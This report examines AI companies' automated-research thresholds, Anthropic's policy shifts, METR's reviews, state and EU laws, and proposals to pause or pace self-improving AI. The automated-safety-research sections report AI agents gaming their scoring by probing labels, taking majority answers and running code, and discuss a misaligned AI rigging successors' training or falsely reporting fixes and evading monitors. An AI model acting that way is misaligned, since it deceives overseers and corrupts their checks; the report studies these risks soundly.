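Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that Anthropic observe or expect its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

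Anthropic illustrates "twice the rate" by supposing that in a normal year compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, so the gain would be 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

The table compares this with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version.

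| Company | Trigger based on help or speed | Trigger based on automation | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Models could replace all its research staff | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports |
| OpenAI | AI helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Stronger security at the first level, and a halt to development at the second until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
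| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security at each level, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

OpenAI makes the strongest promise to halt, but the trigger could come late. If progress ran at five times the 2024 pace for four months before OpenAI acted, the company would have made as much progress as in twenty months at the 2024 pace. A superhuman research agent might trigger the halt sooner, if OpenAI had a reliable test for one. Google DeepMind's first trigger has no number, so the company has to decide what "substantially" means, and it has a commercial reason to set the bar high.

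Measuring progress in automated research is difficult for everyone. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research no longer reveal much because its models do too well on them. The company now has to rely more on trends in overall capability and on what its staff report. Both are open to dispute, and capability trends show an acceleration only after it has happened.

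### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's position changed a great deal in four months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's second risk report |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report and puts the acceleration from AI below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | It warns investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
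| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | It tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expects to build |

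Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two entries are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy's words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast. That is sensible, since a company that waited for benchmark scores to prove an acceleration would be responding to research it had finished months earlier.

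But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment of its progress. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The clearest public statement that a leading company had met its threshold for automated research was therefore in an amendment to a stock-market filing. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, which may be why the disclosure appeared there first.

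METR had been criticising Anthropic's evidence for months. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it, and would probably have rejected the conclusion too if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release.

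Apart from the flaws in the staff survey described earlier, METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic's argument left out the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before it could automate all of it. METR later found roughly this situation at Anthropic. METR asked for larger surveys with more precise questions, and for indicators that would give earlier warning. Anthropic planned to revise the report, but the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

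The August report had a different problem. Anthropic expressed more certainty in the public version than in the private one that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both versions are defensible, but readers of the public one would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own researchers did.

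METR's disagreement with Anthropic was fairly narrow. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it by early November. The delay is more worrying, because METR published its view of the July models 113 days after the report's cut-off date, and Anthropic had released newer models by then.

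### What happens once a company meets its threshold

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

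The industry list is much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong argument that even a government-backed team could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Because AI may have done much of the research behind these arguments, the developer should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

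Anthropic's own plan has several parts, and some are under way:

- **Security research.** Anthropic promised "moonshot" projects to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic said in April that it had launched them, though the policy requires it to complete them.
- **"Eyes on everything".** The company will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for bad behaviour by people or AI systems.
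- **Alignment assessments.** It will study how its models behave, partly by examining their internal workings and partly by testing whether its own audits can be fooled.
- **Attacks on its own safeguards.** Its internal testers must get better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached its goal for this in October, almost three months early.

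The completed item is an achievement, but it has little to do with automated research. Anthropic's automated attacker competed with outsiders at getting past filters meant to stop the public from using Claude to make biological weapons. An AI agent that quietly sabotages an experiment inside the company doesn't have to get past those filters. Filters can also fail at their intended purpose without anyone noticing. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months.

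Logging is more relevant, since it could help people reconstruct what AI systems did to their successors. But other AI systems read most of the logs, and the company may understand less of what those systems find as research speeds up. Anthropic warned investors that it might "lose visibility" into processes that people would then struggle to understand or control.

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, arguing that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may well be true. But OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. If every leading company makes its restraint depend on the others, the thresholds may not restrain any of them.

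Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it is about to pass the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk. Because several companies are only months apart, this condition is unlikely to be met when a delay would matter most.

The company can still do more than its policy requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, less than three weeks after the filing. Like the withdrawal of two models in June, the pause doesn't by itself stop the company from using the models internally.

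### Who checks the company

Anthropic's policy covers internal deployment more fully than most laws do. It requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already described. That deadline is reasonable at today's pace of progress but would be much too long during an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic also requires a full outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. The November decision exposes a gap in this rule, because Anthropic says it has met the threshold based on models it *expects* to build, and that its current models haven't crossed it. It could argue that the rule doesn't apply yet, although the plan for a company at the threshold also includes outside review. Anthropic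 could easily remove the doubt by treating the threshold as met for this rule too.

The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate. Outside reviewers can embarrass the company but can't stop it from going ahead. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, can ask for an outside review at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that the trust had not requested one of the August report, and he thinks it should next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, which suggests that Anthropic sometimes accepts more scrutiny than it has to.

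The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, compares companies' preparations in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. One area, "existential safety", includes whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI at or above human level. No company scored higher than a D in that area, though Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall.

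These grades are expert judgements, and a company that keeps a good plan secret will get a bad one. The institute also chose the indicators, and it has a strong view about the answer. But secrecy can't easily explain the low grades of companies that publish long safety frameworks. A framework can carefully describe how to test a model and still lack a good plan for what to do if the model fails.

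### What the laws cover

GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Building on the frameworks made the laws easier to pass and comply with, but it also carried over a weakness, since the laws largely let each company decide which risks are acceptable. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify what companies must measure.

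California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes furthest on internal deployment. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of these risks. The law defines a catastrophe by its results, such as more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so a company whose research had doubled in speed would have to report this only if it thought the speed-up made such an event more likely. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025.

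New York's similar RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fast reporting would help with an event like the break-in at Hugging Face. But an intelligence explosion might not produce one until late, because each step could look like an unusually good month of research.

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when assessing risk. But most of the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and the Act largely leaves out models used only internally. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers in California could argue that the duties don't yet apply to that model.

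President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also focuses on release. It calls for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result works like a licensing system because the government has also used export controls and informal requests to delay releases. Even a strict licence for releases would not cover a model that a company never intended to release. It could also give companies a reason to keep their strongest models internal for longer.

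### Seeing an explosion early

As a first step, Chan and colleagues propose that companies give governments and independent auditors standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, who supervises the AI systems and what has gone wrong. Companies would also report how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers. Economists need those figures to estimate the returns to research effort, which would help show whether an acceleration is likely to sustain itself.

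Reports depend on companies describing themselves honestly, so Chan and colleagues also suggest outside tests before a company starts using a model internally. Inspectors could also work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants and large banks. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a limited, voluntary version of this, and Anthropic could redact what METR published. A government inspector could share trade secrets with officials who have the power to act while keeping them from competitors.

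Inspectors would also need to know what counts as dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has started a project on this question. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

Thresholds based on a model's ability or a company's speed can miss differences in how companies use AI. Suppose two companies use the same model. In the first, the model suggests changes to training code, which people test and approve. In the second, the model chooses the changes, runs the training and judges the result. Both companies would get the same score on a test of the model, and they might progress at the same rate for a while, but the second has far fewer chances to catch a misaligned system. A rule based on how the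 model is used could fix this by requiring stronger safeguards when AI both changes a training process and decides whether the change was safe. Inspectors could check for that arrangement without having to forecast AI research.

### Slowing it down, and living with it

If the warning signs appeared, governments would need ways to act on them. Chan and colleagues suggest allowing development to continue only with safeguards such as reliable monitoring, or limiting how fast capabilities can increase. Data-centre operators could prepare to pause particular research workloads without shutting down everything else. Companies could test the riskiest systems on networks with no outside connection. Countries could share information about incidents, run war games and develop ways to verify that they are each complying with an agreement.

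Other proposals would help society adapt. Governments could write emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, use AI to speed up their own work, and pay for medical defences against engineered diseases. They could also require the AI systems they use to obey the law, and give citizens and civil society groups timely access to AI to help them detect and contest abuses. These last two measures address the danger that a government with obedient AI would no longer need the cooperation of its officials.

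The proposals vary a lot in how ready they are. Governments already know how to require reports, but to limit capability growth, they would need an agreed measure of capability, and companies still disagree about what to measure. Chan and colleagues present their list as options to consider and don't say how large an increase in capability would be too much. The list is a good agenda for officials, but they could not use most of it if an intelligence explosion began next month.

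### Rules that protect the leaders

One objection is that early rules would help the companies already ahead. A report that costs $5 million to prepare is a trivial expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work for the leading companies, propose applying the strictest rules only to companies at the frontier or above some level of capability. That should protect small companies, but not necessarily a large one trying to catch up.

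Limits on the pace of progress could entrench the leaders more directly. Suppose a law allows each company's models to at most double in capability each year. If the leader starts at 100 on some scale and its rival at 50, they will be at 200 and 100 after a year if both grow at the limit. The rival can't legally catch up as long as the leader keeps growing at that rate. A fixed capability ceiling for all companies would let the rival catch up, but the leader would have more reason to oppose it.

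Governments could also abuse the rules. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. That company might then gain a decisive lead, creating the concentration of power that the rules were meant to prevent. Emergency powers would be especially dangerous if officials could use them based on secret evidence.

This is a strong argument against giving officials broad discretion, but it doesn't support leaving things as they are. The US government can already restrict models without a law written for the purpose, as its June order against Anthropic showed. Officials would have less room for favouritism than they have now under a law that specified the evidence required, applied the same test to every company and let a court review the decision quickly. Such a law would take time to write, and legislators would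 have to agree on the test before they knew which company would fail it first.

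## Whether safety research can speed up and developers can slow down

Laws and safety plans take time to write, and AI research is getting faster. Safety work could catch up if AI did much of it, or if developers slowed their capability work until people were ready. AI companies began trying both in 2026.

### An experiment in automated safety research

In April 2026 Anthropic gave AI agents a problem that stands in for supervising AI more intelligent than people. A strong model learns from examples labelled by a weaker one, which gets many of the labels wrong. The strong model might copy these mistakes or use its own knowledge to do better. The score measures how much of the possible improvement over the weak model it achieves. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a strong model that reaches 75% with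 the weak model's labels scores 0.75, because it gained 15 of the possible 20 percentage points.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours combined, and scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The copies designed their own experiments and shared findings and code, but the researchers had chosen the problem, written the scoring rule and given each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without different starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

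The comparison makes the agents look better than they were. Assuming eight-hour days, the two researchers spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning existing methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on that test.

Results on other tasks are more informative. The agents developed their methods on data about which of two chat replies people prefer. Their best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, but another scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong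 Researcher*, the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, calls it only one of the best and gives its original score as 0.78. The production test is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

The agents also cheated. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and had the strong model choose it without consulting the teacher. On the coding task, one ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents found correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether their score went up. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but had not predicted any of these tricks.

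### From small models to a real one

In August, Anthropic had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On deception they averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. The agents' best method was also only 20% better than the best human one.

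Another part of the study more closely resembled a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Its solution used only about 2,000 training examples.

Anthropic has mixed evidence on whether alignment training carries over to new situations. The April method did not clearly help a production model, while the August methods worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could teach a model new bad habits. The company has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026),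 a Chinese news report, says Anthropic has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Benchmarks can also miss very rare or new failures.

### Which research gains more from automation

Automation could speed up safety research and still leave it further behind capability research. Agents do best when they have a score to improve, and capability research has plenty of scores. Anthropic chose its April problem because progress on it could be scored, and acknowledges that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems. Researchers can usually tell when a capability method has failed because the model does no better, whereas a failed safety method may produce a model that merely looks safe in tests. Ord similarly expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risks more than the research and deliberation that reduce them.

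Suppose AI speeds up 90% of capability work and 50% of safety work tenfold, while the rest takes as long as before. Capability research would then go 5.3 times as fast, and safety research only 1.8 times.

Compute could have the opposite effect, because safety research usually needs fewer chips and automated safety researchers would spend less time waiting for experiments. If labour had a weight of 0.8 in safety research and 0.5 in capability research, ten times as much labour would make safety research 6.3 times as fast and capability research 3.2 times as fast. Nobody has measured these weights, or the share of safety work that AI can do, well enough to know which effect is larger.

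Wen and colleagues argue that safety research is short of people rather than ideas, and that agents could take over the well-defined problems while people work on the vaguer ones. Running many cheap experiments might also make up for poor judgement about which to run. They hope that better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones will eventually help train agents to judge work on the vaguer problems too, though someone would still have to check that the agents judge correctly. People would mainly design tests that agents can't game, which the April experiment shows is hard.

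Companies also have some control over the outcome. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 12%, it could run twice as many automated safety researchers, and its other research would lose only about 6% of its compute.

### Successors that inherit a fault

Handing safety research to AI is riskier if the AI is misaligned. It could choose training examples that preserve its own aims in the next model, write tests that miss the problem, or report that a fix worked when it didn't. Ord warns that a single misaligned system might corrupt every system after it. The harm could also be less deliberate. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June essay, says the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more common and less understood as they build their successors, and that people might lack the tools to tell whether this was happening.

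The same essay offers a hopeful alternative, in which models are aligned well enough to find solutions people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they can't. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) is doubtful about relying on this. He calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms, because building the system that takes over the work would be the last alignment work people do. If they got that system wrong, they could not correct it later.

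People don't have to hand over everything. A company could have an older model, which it has studied for longer, propose fixes for a newer one, as Sonnet 5 did for Opus 4.8. It could also use a separate model to watch for cheating. In the August study, such a monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of agents' work, or 2.4%. The monitor relied on the agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which Anthropic warns future models may not do.

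People can also check some of the work directly. Reading 2,000 training examples at a minute each would take about 33 hours, although a reader might not spot everything a model would learn from them. A reader could keep up with a new model every few months, but not with one every day.

### Starting because the other side might

Developers could give themselves more time by slowing down, but each may expect the others to carry on. Conitzer models this as a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and causes expected damage *d* to both players. If a second project adds as much damage as the first, the result depends on *d*:

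- **Below ½:** both start, and both are better off than if neither had.
- **Between ½ and 1:** both start, although both would be better off if neither had. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- **Above 1:** neither starts, because the damage to the player who starts outweighs the benefit.

A second project might not add to the danger. Perhaps self-improving AI would destroy humanity whoever built it, or perhaps it would never do so. The table shows the payoffs when *d* is 1½, with A's payoff listed first.

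| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −½, −½ | −½, −1½ |
| **A waits** | −1½, −½ | 0, 0 |

If B waits, A does better by waiting too. But if B starts, A suffers the damage anyway and may as well take the benefit. The same is true for B, so both may start only because each expects the other to, even though both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

In the table, starting always gives −½, while waiting gives −1½ multiplied by the chance that the other player starts. Starting is therefore the better choice once that chance is above one in three. If *d* were 4, it would have to be above three in four. Fear of falling behind makes starting more tempting. If it lowers the payoff for waiting while the other starts by another 1, the one-in-three threshold drops to one in five.

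Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a shared house that may be extremely flammable. They have always lit small candles, and they keep lighting candles out of habit even when only very large ones are available. AI companies may likewise keep pushing ahead out of habit in a much more dangerous situation.

The remedy depends on which game developers are playing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement, so the agreement needs penalties. In the Stag Hunt, neither side wants to break an agreement it trusts the other to keep, so reliable information about the other side may be enough. Conitzer thinks the damage probably lies between his two extremes. He also notes that real developers have no single button to press, though they could create a clear decision by agreeing on a red line.

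### What a verified pause would need

Anthropic's position in June resembled that of a cautious player in the Stag Hunt. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and expected to join if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that one company pausing alone would mostly change who was in the lead. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing the week before. A conditional promise also doesn't require a company to do anything until its competitors act.

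A pause would work only if several well-funded companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each could confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify limits on dangerous technology, but such arrangements took decades to build. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

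Inspectors could find most large data centres, but the same chips can serve customers, run experiments or train a model. To tell which, inspectors would need trustworthy records of what the chips were doing, or access to the companies' systems. Even a verified agreement to halt large training runs would leave researchers free to look for better algorithms in small experiments, unless it covered those too.

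Agreeing on when to resume could be just as hard. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for proceeding with recursive self-improvement. Its members filled a spreadsheet with suggestions, from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks some members were imagining a stronger version of today's AI, while others were imagining systems that think in ways people can't follow.

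### A waiting period between generations

By November, Anthropic's chief executive was less supportive of a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow it down. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies. It would also limit the speed of self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development. He also supports coordination with China on safety.

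Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. The delay directly affects development inside the company, unlike the pause in public releases.

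The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could get longer. If a generation takes 90 days, the wait slows the loop by only about 13%. If AI cut the generation time to 14 days, the wait would halve the pace, and if AI cut it to one day, the loop would run fifteen times slower than it would without the wait. The rule therefore has little effect now but would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, when it would allow at most 26 generations a year. It could become much less effective if the company kept improving one model without counting each version as new.

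### Limits on how capable AI becomes

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their concern that humans might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

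In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". A limit that can rise is still a limit if someone outside the company decides when it rises. But without a numerical limit and an outside judge, the proposal doesn't yet commit OpenAI to stopping anything.

The number could be perplexity, or pretraining loss, which Jakub Pachocki suggests companies use as part of the basis for shared limits. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers limits based on perplexity much better than limiting compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Replying for Anthropic, Kaplan offers to work on shared measures but sees three problems with perplexity.

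Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports his examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

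Companies could also get around the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push them to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would fix the first problem and reduce the third. The second would remain, because any limit gives companies a reason to make their models look weak. Evaluators are used to looking for exaggeration, since ordinary benchmarks reward high scores. Under a capability limit, they would have to check for understated results and would need enough access to repeat the tests themselves.

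### What delay would cost

Slowing down would also postpone the benefits of AI. Amodei hopes it will help cure major diseases, and Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring cures forward by years or decades. OpenAI argues that more capable AI also strengthens defences against cyberattacks. Amodei's other main argument is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

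The deaths caused by delaying AI's medical benefits can be roughly compared with the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, a delay that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save as many lives on average. Someone who puts that chance at several per cent should therefore accept a fairly long delay, provided it does lower the risk.

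A delay could raise the risk if only the careful developers observe it and a reckless one takes the lead. It could also lead to a faster burst of progress afterward if chips and ideas accumulate while training stops, as MacAskill and Moorhouse warn. A year's delay is much more useful if all the leading developers observe it and use it to test their safeguards than if one company just waits.
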